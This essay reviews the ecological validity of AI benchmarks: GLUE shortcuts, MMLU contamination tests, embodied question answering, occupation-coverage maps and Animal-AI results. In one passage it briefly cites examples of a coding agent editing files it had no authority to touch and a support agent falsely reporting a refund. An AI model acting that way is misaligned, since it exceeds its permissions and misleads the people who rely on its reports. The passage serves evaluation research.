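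Visual question answering models of the time struggled on VizWiz, especially with reading text. Blind people have good reason to ask what a label says or to ask about something outside the frame, while a sighted worker who can see the whole picture does not. A developer who relied on the VQA score would therefore have overestimated the product and might not have noticed that it needed to read labels or ask for another photograph. Because the questions and the photographs both changed, the comparison doesn't separate their effects. That hardly matters for predicting how well the product would work, since blind users supply both, but a researcher trying to find out why the models failed would need to vary them one at a time.

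### Questions in the middle of a task

VizWiz users asked questions about single photographs, whereas *Is This It?* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2024) studied people who needed help while their hands were busy. Nine participants wore a mixed-reality headset running Sigma, an assistant that displays the steps of a task, reads them aloud and answers questions. They made coffee, reset a coffee machine, changed a computer's hard drive, made badges and bound notebooks. The team analysed 284 remarks from 26 sessions, excluding simple commands such as "next step".

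Only 38% of the remarks were requests for help. Another 42% were people talking to themselves, 13% were about moving between steps, and 7% acknowledged something Sigma had said. Sigma therefore first had to determine whether to answer. The words alone were often not enough to determine this. Of 33 remarks that the speech recogniser transcribed as "Ok", 12 meant that the person had finished the step, 11 were self-talk and 10 were acknowledgements. Some requests were phrased as statements, such as "This is not going in."

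Bohus and colleagues compared the remarks of Sigma's users with OpenEQA, a set of questions for embodied systems. The OpenEQA questions came from people who watched videos of homes and imagined using an assistant. They asked things like "What is on the left side of the bed?" and "How can I clean the room?" Sigma's users asked "What is the base housing again?" and "How much force should I use on the handle?" They mostly wanted to connect the instructions with the objects in front of them. The word "it" appeared in 21% of their remarks and 3% of the OpenEQA questions.

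One participant held up a part and asked, "Is this it?" An assistant can learn from a transcript that "it" is the part named in the last instruction, and from a photograph that "this" is the object in the person's hand, but it needs both to understand the question. OpenEQA asked people to imagine being users, which is closer to the deployment setting than asking them to defeat a robot, but their questions still differed from this one.

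The study was a pilot with nine paid people in a laboratory, on tasks the researchers chose, so the percentages would probably change with other people, other tasks or another assistant. For example, people asked what the base housing was because Sigma had used the term without making its meaning clear, and a better assistant might never prompt the question. Because the system helps create the environment in which it works, Bohus and colleagues propose putting improved models back into the application and collecting new conversations rather than relying on one fixed set.

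### How many benchmarks resemble real use

VQA and OpenEQA might be unusually artificial. For a broader survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts coded 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They assessed whether each task was ecologically valid, which the codebook defined as "would a person really use a model in this way?" This definition makes the deployment setting the standard. Reviewers could choose more than one answer for each benchmark, so the shares of benchmarks given each answer add up to more than 100%.

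| Kind of task | Example | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world task | Turning a request into a database query | Less than 10% |
| Partly real-world task | Shopping requests from real people, carried out on a mock website | 32.3% |
| Representative task | Exam-style science questions | 36.9% |
| Constructed task | Questions about what characters in an invented conversation believe | 40.7% |

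Constructed tasks were the only kind in 28.5% of the benchmarks. These figures describe academic work up to 2024 and rest on difficult judgements. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, agreement across all the categorical questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even the category for complete real-world tasks is generous. Its example comes from Dr.Spider, which builds on Spider, the set of database questions written by students who didn't want the answers. People do ask for database queries, but these questions aren't necessarily the ones they would ask.

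For another codebook item, the reviewers checked whether a benchmark's creators had compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, such as comparing scores on a medical quiz with a model's performance in supporting doctors. They recorded such a comparison for 23 benchmarks, about 5%, and noted that a further 119 were themselves realistic. Those benchmarks may be realistic, but as with the clinic's mock supermarket, realism alone does not show that results carry over to the real setting.

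### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

A benchmark can be realistic and still cover only a small part of the world. Several teams have measured this for paid work by matching test items to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, their tasks and the general activities they involve. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks for *agents*, systems that act over many steps in an environment such as a web browser. Two people checked 90 of the matches, with about 90% agreement.

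Computing and mathematical occupations employ 7.6% of American workers but account for about 45% of the benchmark examples that Wang and colleagues counted (8,622 of 19,179), according to the summary *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and largely omit dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to researchers choosing what is convenient, namely tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check.

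Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, applies a similar method to 29 benchmarks. It counts an O\*NET task as covered if a language model matches at least five test prompts to it. On that basis, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%, and reach 208 of 923 occupations. Lawyers' tasks are well covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly appear. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

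Mercor stands to gain if people conclude that more tests are needed, because it supplies human experts to AI laboratories and runs its own benchmarks, called APEX, which are among the 29. The company does publish the weaknesses of its estimate. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look too low. It also excluded tests that leading models have already mastered and tests that ask questions about a task instead of having the model carry it out, and it limited the number of benchmarks from each job family. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used different criteria and had broader coverage, testing models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET and collecting over 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs.

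Mercor also seems to disagree with Wang and colleagues about what drives coverage. On Mercor's map, a task is more likely to be covered if its occupation has a larger total wage bill, which suggests that benchmark makers favor occupations that account for more pay. Wang and colleagues found that coverage matched both employment and pay poorly. Mercor's limit on each job family may partly explain the difference, because it holds down the number of software tests, which dominate Wang and colleagues' count. Both agree that the gaps are large, and Mercor's 90% is better read as a rough figure for one list of benchmarks than as a fact about the economy.

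Coverage is also weak evidence of realism. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities and finds that they cover 24. The rest are physical and managerial activities. One of the 24, "Assisting and Caring for Others", has 21 benchmarks, nine of which are versions of MMLU. A multiple-choice question about medicine is related to caring for people, but a nurse would not recognise it as part of the job. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between *relevance*, which a match with O\*NET can establish, and *representativeness*, which depends on whether the item has the scope, context and complexity of the work.

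Tests drawn from workers' own jobs make it clearer which environment their results apply to. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built tasks for 44 occupations from the work of experienced professionals. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They judged the tasks still too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) went further by sampling from a single workplace, their own research organisation, Epoch AI. They tested models on recurring tasks there, including graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards they expect of staff. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools. The two best scored 65% on average, a result that applies to one small, identified organisation.

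### Whether the system needs a body

If the setting depends on the claim, an embodied test could have low ecological validity, and a test without a body could have high ecological validity. Room2Room is an example of the first. A simulated robot moves through a realistic 3D model of a house, following written directions to go upstairs, walk past a piano, turn right at the end of a hallway and "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." De Vries and colleagues point out that the destinations are random, and that people will want household robots to do things like find and pick up objects. Someone who wants a cup from the kitchen is unlikely to give the robot step-by-step directions.

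Room2Room could still be useful for studying household robots, because findings from artificial tasks sometimes carry over, as those from Jost's nonsense syllables did. Someone would have to show that robots with higher scores also fetch more cups. The same simulation might have greater ecological validity for a different claim. If a hospital wanted robots that follow spoken directions from staff to unfamiliar rooms, route instructions would be exactly what its users say.

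A text-only support desk is an example of the second kind. Customers type their complaints, and the system reads the company's policies, looks up orders and issues refunds. A test could use requests from real customers, including vague and angry ones, and give the system the same records and permissions as the real desk. This would be a situated task with a closed loop, since each reply affects what the customer types next. The real system has no camera or limbs, so giving it a simulated body would add nothing to the test.

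Some deployments don't need a closed loop. For example, a system that detects duplicate questions as people post them on a website only has to compare two questions and return yes or no. GLUE's Quora task has the same form, so a recent random sample of question pairs from that website would make a static benchmark with high ecological validity for this one use. A score on that benchmark would be poor evidence of how well a system understands a conversation.

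Chess is a harder case because the game is artificial. The closest guidance from de Vries and colleagues is their exemption for popular games such as Minecraft, which they consider promising settings for language interfaces because many people already play them. By the same reasoning, chess is a naturally occurring setting because people play it, watch it and pay for help with it. Full games under normal time limits are therefore an ecologically valid test of a chess engine, the program that chooses the moves. Puzzles are a less valid test because the solver knows there is something to find. Neither test would show that the engine can plan a military campaign or a product launch. The test requires a robot body only if the claim is about a robot that moves the pieces.

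To be ecologically valid, a test needs to include the demands of the setting that affect performance. For a household robot, these include controlling a body. Sigma never moves anything itself, but it has to see what is in the user's hand and hear how the user says "Ok". A body is therefore not necessary for ecological validity, and Room2Room shows that it is not sufficient either. Critics of MMLU and GLUE who call for embodied tests are right about the robot, but embodiment would be the wrong kind of realism for the support desk.

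The same reasoning applies to tests that already look like real work. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported fault from an open-source software project and runs the project's tests on the repaired code. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), three Microsoft practitioners, argue in their position paper *The Illusion of Evaluation* that the ecological validity of SWE-bench and similar agent tests must be established for each product. A product's users, tools, permissions and safeguards may differ from those in the test. A coding agent can complete the requested change but also alter files it had no authority to touch, and an agent at a support desk can say it has issued a refund when no money has moved. To detect these failures, the evaluator has to check the list of changed files or the company's ledger.

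Palia and colleagues base their argument on experience and illustrative cases rather than an experiment, and acting on it would be hard for developers. Before launch, developers have no real users to sample, and afterwards privacy rules may block access to users' conversations. Palia and colleagues do allow evidence from one configuration to be used for another, provided that someone identifies what has changed and explains how the changes could affect the result. A SWE-bench score would need little explanation for an assistant that repairs open-source code with the same harness, but much more for one that edits a bank's private code, where passing the tests is only part of what the bank requires.

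## The argument that answering questions misses what action requires

Even someone who has named the right setting may wonder why a written test should miss anything that matters there. The usual argument against MMLU and GLUE has three premises:

1. A system can score highly on a static benchmark without having the capacity that the benchmark's name suggests.
2. Situated tasks demand perception, integration of context and adaptive action, and static benchmarks demand little or none of these.
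3. Being able to answer the questions does not guarantee having these other abilities.

The argument's premises support the conclusion that situated tasks can reveal strengths and gaps that static tests miss. They do not support the stronger conclusion that static tests reveal nothing about how well a system acts. Two abilities can be correlated without one guaranteeing the other, just as height and weight are correlated, and a score for one is then evidence about the other. How strongly question answering correlates with acting has to be measured.

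Tan and Jaiswal (2023) come close to the strong conclusion in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a machine that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks and surroundings. Tan and Jaiswal expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced that a system has AGI until it has operated a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for a long time. But this is a prediction about what would persuade researchers, who can be wrong to ignore other evidence.

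### Shortcuts in GLUE's inference tasks

The best-known evidence for the argument's first premise comes from inference tasks like those in GLUE, where a system decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). To build SNLI, a large data set for this kind of task, crowdworkers read a photograph's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence was that at least three people were on the dock, the possible one was that she was supporting her family, and the false one was that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks".

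Workers who write thousands of such sentences fall into habits, such as making true sentences vaguer, adding a purpose to merely possible ones and putting "not" or "nobody" into false ones. The word "cat" also became a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting program on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI items and about 53% of items in MultiNLI, the source of GLUE's MNLI task. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

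This experiment is an *ablation*, the removal of one source of information or one component to see how performance changes. The word-counter's success revealed a *shortcut*, a regularity in the items that yields correct answers without the capacity being tested. Gururangan and colleagues then divided the items into those the word-counter got right and those it got wrong. They tested three leading models that were given both sentences. On one of MultiNLI's two test sets, the best of these models scored 87.6% on the first group and 64.1% on the second.

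McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that involve both sentences. In MultiNLI's training data, they counted 2,158 pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis and entailed it, and only 261 in which it contained every word but did not entail it. A model could therefore do well by looking for repeated words. Their test, HANS, targets three such shortcuts with 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of them.

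| Rule a model might learn | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Accept any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

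Four models trained on MultiNLI, including Google's BERT, almost always answered that the hypothesis followed. Where the rule gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Training on examples like those in HANS made the failures less severe, which suggests that the rule had rarely led to errors on the original training data.

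GLUE's pronoun task, WNLI, has a related weakness. It derives from the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system has to decide what a pronoun refers to. For example, it might read that a tree crashed through a roof and that "it" now needs repairing. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a system can use word associations to find the answer. Ananya describes an experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned such sentences into nonsense that people would not be expected to solve. The language model RoBERTa still chose the answer marked correct at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

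### A possible shortcut is not always a shortcut taken

If a word-counter can predict the labels without seeing the premise, a model could ignore the premise too, but a model given both sentences may still use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make and test this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took items that a model had solved by a shortcut and rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox crossing the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

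A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept giving the old label and got every edited item wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the original, flawed data, got about 73% of the edited SNLI items right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. It did worst, at 42%, when an edit turned a merely possible hypothesis into one that followed from the premise, so the shortcut had some effect. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a good score from partial input is a warning sign that calls for further tests. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the work to more tasks and data sets and found that some models given the full input do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

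HANS is stronger evidence than the hypothesis-only experiments because it includes items on which the shortcut and the correct reasoning lead to different answers. The models in all these studies are old, so their failures don't show how current models read sentences, but the flaw in the data has persisted. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested inference items written by language models. A classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's items correctly, compared with 72% of SNLI's own, so GPT-4 seems to have picked up the crowdworkers' habits.

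### Rewording, stripping and replacing MMLU-type questions

Models can sometimes identify the correct answer in MMLU from the options alone, much as they can in GLUE from the hypothesis alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models beat chance on MMLU when they saw only the options. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy more on complete questions than on options alone, as one would expect if they were mainly using the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 23% from the options alone on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. On an imitation of MMLU with questions and options written by a language model, accuracy from the options alone reached 61%.

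The reverse experiment keeps the question and removes the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, did this with medical exam questions like those in MMLU. Across 14 models, average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and the two models specialised for medicine fell furthest. Part of the fall comes from the change of format. Some exam questions make little sense without their options, and another language model judged whether each free answer matched the stored one, so a reasonable alternative could count as an error. But doctors don't get four possible diagnoses to choose from, so the lower figure is more relevant to claims about clinical use.

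High scores may also come from contamination, meaning that a model trained on the test items. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this for one question in four. This doesn't prove that they had seen the questions, because some sets of options are distinctive enough to allow a good guess. The models' accuracy also held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that memory of particular items was not the main source of their scores.

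*None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the other answers is right, so a model had to reject all the wrong options instead of recognising the right one. Accuracy fell by an average of about 57% on MMLU and 50% on a set of unpublished Spanish university entrance questions. The researchers interpreted the larger fall on the public questions as a sign of contamination. It probably is one, but accuracy fell nearly as much on questions the models are unlikely to have seen, so most of the fall must have another cause, which may be that rejecting three wrong options is harder.

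Rewording questions is the most popular check for memorisation, since a model that has memorised a question should do worse on a paraphrase. Accuracy does usually drop. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports a drop for two small models on school science questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports results for six models on 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% when the questions referred to their subjects indirectly.

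The averages don't show how much results varied between models. GPT-4o scored nearly nine points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29% on the originals, barely above chance, which suggests that the harness misread its answers. The study's web search is more useful. It found a substantial part of the question's wording along with the correct answer for 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions. Training data taken from the web is likely to include some of these.

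*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives another reason for caution about rewording. Models often answer the original question correctly and fail a paraphrase, as the contamination theory predicts, but in many cases they do the reverse, which memorising the original can't explain. A model whose answers depend on wording will produce both patterns, whether or not it has seen the test.

The best way to study contamination is to introduce it deliberately, as *Hubble* (2025) did by training language models on text that included test items. What the models learned from those items did not transfer to *minimal pairs*, near-copies that differ in a detail that changes the answer. Seeing a test item can therefore improve the score on that item without improving the underlying capacity, as stated in the first premise. For MMLU, multiple-choice options and exposure to test items probably inflate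 scores by an amount that varies from model to model. None of these studies shows that the strongest models lack the knowledge that most of the questions test.

### When the stored answer is not what people think

A score can also mislead because people disagree with the official answers. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of social and common-sense judgement and had 117 people rate every answer option from 0 to 100. On average, their responses matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions but only 45% for deciding whether a remark is supportive, where random guessing would give 50%. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially labelled "unsupportive", but people gave the remark an average rating of 69, where 100 means definitely supportive.

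The 69.7% figure measures agreement across individual responses, so it doesn't mean that 30% of the labels are wrong. If seven in ten people chose the official answer to every item, agreement would be 70% even though the majority was always in line with the benchmark. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, and their study doesn't cover MMLU or GLUE. MMLU includes factual questions, such as the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, whose answers don't depend on opinion. The study's results matter most for claims that a model judges as people do, because on a benchmark with a single answer per item, a model can get full marks by matching the benchmark's creators where ordinary people are divided.

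### A model that answered questions about homes it had not seen

Moving a test into a realistic setting does not remove shortcuts. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about homes and offices, meant for assistants in smart glasses and robots. A language model rated each free-form answer from 1 to 5 for its match with a human answer, and the average was rescaled to run from 0 to 100. People who watched recordings of these places scored 86.8. GPT-4V, given 50 frames from each recording, scored 49.6 on a sample of the questions. GPT-4 scored 33.5 from the text of the questions alone.

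The questions had no answer options, so the text-only model must have relied on general knowledge of homes. Asked how to cool down a room, it can suggest opening a window or turning on a fan, and many rooms have a window or a fan. On questions about spatial relations, the models with visual information often did no better than those without it. In the version where an agent has to explore the building, GPT-4V's lead over text-only GPT-4 shrank to 6.3 points.

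Models have improved a great deal since. Wizwand's *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA Episodes up to 32 frames*, a collection of published scores, lists Gemini 3 Flash at 76.8. It has no text-only score for the same model, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain comes from better use of the pictures and how much from better guesses.

The problem goes back to the first data set for embodied question answering. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) reports that simple programs that read only the question generally matched or beat agents that moved through a simulated house and looked around. All but six of the test questions had also occurred in the training data, so a program could look up the usual answer.

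*Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) closes off this shortcut by pairing every question with two Minecraft environments that give different answers. For example, when the question is whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest, the answer is yes in one world and no in the other. A model that sees only the question and the two options averages 50%, whether it gives the same answer both times or guesses. Text-only GPT-4o scored 50.7%, compared with 82.7% when it was given screenshots from people who had explored the worlds.

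Writing questions carefully can also help prevent models from answering them without the recordings. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a set of four-option questions about long first-person recordings, a small text-only model scored 23.8%, slightly below chance. This is reassuring, but a stronger model might find clues that this one missed.

### What perception, context and action add

The second premise depends on the meanings of its three terms. *Perception* is finding the facts a task requires in raw input, such as a camera image or a crowded screen, when nobody has picked them out beforehand. *Integration of context* is combining the instruction, earlier observations and general knowledge into a judgement that none of them supports alone. *Adaptive action* is choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones, which includes acting only to gather information and changing the plan when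 it fails.

Static benchmarks require some of this. GLUE's inference tasks require a system to combine two sentences, and a question about a long video requires perception and a lot of context. But a static benchmark can't require adaptive action, because each item ends when the system answers. Shelton and colleagues' screenshots came from human players, who took an average of 279 actions per question. GPT-4o's score of 82.7% therefore shows that it could read evidence that people had already found.

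*FINDINGDORY* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses household tasks that isolate the use of context. A simulated robot receives a record of 400 to 3,500 pictures from the previous day, during which it moved several objects. It then has to follow an instruction, such as going to a soft toy that it did not move. No single picture contains the answer, so the robot has to work out from the whole record which toys it moved, and then get to one of the others from wherever it is standing. Because the record covers everything relevant, the robot doesn't have to explore, and a failure is easier to trace to memory or navigation.

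The difference between a static question and a situated task has a standard mathematical form. For a static question, a system receives an input *x* and returns an answer *y*, which scores 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. A situated task is a *partially observed decision process*, which consists of

- states *s*, each a complete description of the environment at one moment, including what the agent can't see;
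- observations *o*, the part of the state that reaches the agent;
- actions *a* that the agent can take;
- transitions *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), which says how good it is to take that action in that state.

At step *t*, the agent chooses action *a*ₜ based on its history of observations and actions (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ), and it does well if its total reward over the episode is high. A static question is the special case with one observation, one action and no transitions.

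Suppose an agent has to find a ball in an arena with two walls, and the ball is equally likely to be behind either. The state includes the ball's position, but the agent's first observation shows only the walls. It would look the same wherever the ball was, so no improvement in eyesight would help. The agent has to move. It goes round the left wall and sees nothing. Suppose that the light is poor, and that it overlooks a ball in front of it 20% of the time. The probability that the ball is behind the left wall is now

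(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6,

and the right wall, at 5/6, is the better place to look. If the agent finds nothing there either, it should consider going back to the left, since its first look may have missed the ball. An agent that forgets where it has been may search the same place for ever, and one that can't change its plan will give up after the first wall.

A quiz could include the question, "A ball is behind one of two walls, and it is not behind the left one. Where is it?" Whoever wrote the question has already looked for the ball and decided which facts matter, so the system only has to make the last and easiest inference.

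### How errors add up

Errors also compound in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing a task in which all 20 steps must succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same system would average 95% on a 20-question quiz.

Now suppose the system notices 80% of its errors and tries again once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

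0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and the whole task with probability 0.988²⁰, or about 79%. Noticing errors more than doubles the success rate, although it would not change the quiz score at all, because a quiz takes the first answer.

Noticing and retrying errors can even reverse the ranking a static benchmark would give. A system that gets only 90% of steps right, but notices 80% of its errors and retries once, succeeds at each step with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.972. It completes all 20 steps of a task about 57% of the time, compared with 36% for a system that gets 95% of steps right and never checks.

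The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system can retry without consequences. Real errors tend to cluster, since a system that misunderstands an instruction may get every later step wrong, and it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. But some errors don't matter, and there is often more than one way to finish a task. The calculation shows how rare uncorrected errors have to be, not that long tasks are out of reach. To complete 200 steps nine times out of ten, a system can make only about one such error every 1,900 steps.

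### Whether text can carry what action needs

The third premise is that a system can learn to answer questions without acquiring all these abilities, though it might acquire them that way. Three older lines of thought support this premise.

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal to do. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. Affordances depend on the body as well as the object, so facts about a ledge alone do not determine who can sit on it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that robots should keep sensing the world instead of reasoning from a stored description of it. He also thought AI researchers were wrong to treat language and abstract reasoning as harder than moving and perceiving well, which took far longer to evolve.

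The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this argument about language in 2020. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It knows nothing about life on land but learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other person, facing a bear, asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered sticks or bears and can't work out what would help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside them.

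Tan and Jaiswal add practical examples. A robot planning a route has to determine whether it fits under a beam and whether the floor will bear its weight. A sentence such as "pork belly can be eaten" leaves out that someone has to cook it first, that some people's religion forbids it, and other conditions too numerous to list.

One reply is that people have written down much of what action requires. Recipes, repair manuals, accident reports and complaints about furniture describe what happens when people act, and the internet contains far more text about bears and sticks than the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment ever heard. Code is even more useful because a model can run it and observe the results. A crash gives the program's author information about the computer, whether or not the author has a body. Many models also now learn from pictures and from trial and error, and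 Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to a system trained on more than the form of language.

OpenEQA's text-only result supports this reply. A system scored 33.5 without seeing the building, which is a defect in the test. But the same general knowledge is useful to a robot looking for a kettle, because the robot can use it to try the kitchen first. In the example of the two walls, a system that had read about balls and sloping floors might not start from equal odds.

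Text can't supply the details of a particular situation. An agent has to look to find out where this family left its kettle this morning or whether this beam is lower than usual. Text also rarely records the forces and timing of skilled movement, since most people who can ride a bicycle can't say how they steer. The third premise is therefore strongest for facts about the immediate surroundings and for fine control of a body. It is weaker for general knowledge of how things work, which a model can learn from text and a written test can assess.

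*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,374 written items to test 11 areas of basic knowledge. Each item tests whether a model can tell which of two contexts makes a sentence plausible. All 20 models tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, did worse than people. The models are old, but the result counts against the strong conclusion that answering questions misses what action requires, because a static test found gaps in the sort of knowledge that people use whenever they act.

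### When a system acts better than it answers

The third premise also allows for a system that acts well but answers badly, the reverse of what critics usually expect. Ananya reports a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and other models often failed questions about AI-generated text and images. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox by human standards, since people normally have to understand something before they can write it. The study shows that a question can fail to draw out an ability that a system displays elsewhere, although generating text is not the same as acting in an environment.

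One reason is that questions have *auxiliary demands*, which are things a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. Ying and colleagues cite research by Hu and Frank showing that these demands can hide what a model can do. To get a mark on MMLU, a model has to know the answer, match it to a letter and give the letter in a form that the harness recognises. DeepSeek-R1's 29% probably reflects a failure at the last step. Likewise, a coding agent might describe a fault badly in a quiz but still repair it, because it can run the program and see where it went wrong, so a developer who had only the quiz score would underestimate the agent.

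### The case against GLUE as a general measure

Another criticism of GLUE would hold even if it had no shortcuts. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that a finite dataset can no more represent language understanding in general than a museum can represent the whole world. They compare GLUE to a museum in a children's book that promises to display everything in the world. It has a room for carrots, another for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

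They also object to how GLUE's creators chose the tasks. The creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licences, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. No theory of what understanding involves guided the selection. GLUE covers only English, and it largely neglects *pragmatics* (what people mean beyond what they literally say) and the proper handling of negation. It also mixes knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit. Doing well on all nine tasks shows that a system generalises across them, but doesn't show much about how it handles the rest of language.

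The label "general" has had consequences outside research. When its model DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in January 2021, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for specific tasks in specific contexts, along with ablations, error analysis and audits for particular harms.

Adding embodied tasks to GLUE, such as ones set in a kitchen or an arena with two walls, would not answer this criticism. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark does not become general by including more tasks. A suite of household tasks called a test of "general physical intelligence" would have the same fault as GLUE, because someone would also have chosen its tasks for convenience.

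## What embodied tests have found

If the argument is right, a language model that answers questions well may still do badly when it has to look for things, keep track of what it has done and control a body. Since 2024, several teams have tested this by having language models operate simulated and real robots. The models have changed so much that the 2024 results are already out of date.

### Animal-AI and 59 children

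Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory from 2019 in which a model may have to knock a sphere off a pillar. More than 60 entrants competed that year to build programs that could solve unseen tasks. The organisers later released the tasks as 300 tests with three variants each. The resulting 900 tasks are divided into ten levels of 90, running roughly from easy to hard.

In Level 1 the agent only has to reach food, a green or yellow sphere. Level 2 offers rewards of different values, and Level 3 puts walls, ramps and tunnels in the way. Level 8 hides objects from view, so the agent has to remember that they still exist, and Level 10 requires tool use. If the agent touches a red sphere or a red zone, it loses points and the episode ends. In an orange zone, its reward shrinks twice as fast.

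Mecattaf and colleagues used 40 of these tasks, four from each level, because 59 children aged 6 to 10 had already completed the same 40 in an earlier study. Three leading models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, attempted each task three times, for 12 attempts per level. The models acted through three commands. *Go* moves the agent forwards or backwards by a given number of its own diameters, and *Turn* rotates it by a given number of degrees. *Think* lets the model describe the scene and plan without moving the agent. For example, a model might write that the reward is probably behind it, and then turn 180 degrees.

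The models passed some of the tasks in Levels 1 and 2 and a few in Levels 5, 6 and 8. They rarely succeeded in most of the harder levels. The children did better than the models at every level. The models never outperformed the ten best programs from the 2019 competition either, but those programs, unlike the children, had trained in the same environment. On Levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, the models and the programs had about the same, very low success rates.

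Twelve attempts are too few to distinguish a weak ability from none. A model that could pass a fifth of such attempts would still fail all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹²), and more often if it tends to repeat the same mistake in its three attempts at one task. The levels also depend on one another. A model that rarely gets round a wall in Level 3 has little chance to show in Level 8 whether it remembers what is behind one. The successes in Levels 1 and 2 are therefore easier to interpret than the later failures. They show that the models could pick out a coloured sphere in a picture and correct their course towards it, which takes some perception and adaptive action. The failures in Levels 8 and 10 don't show which ability was missing.

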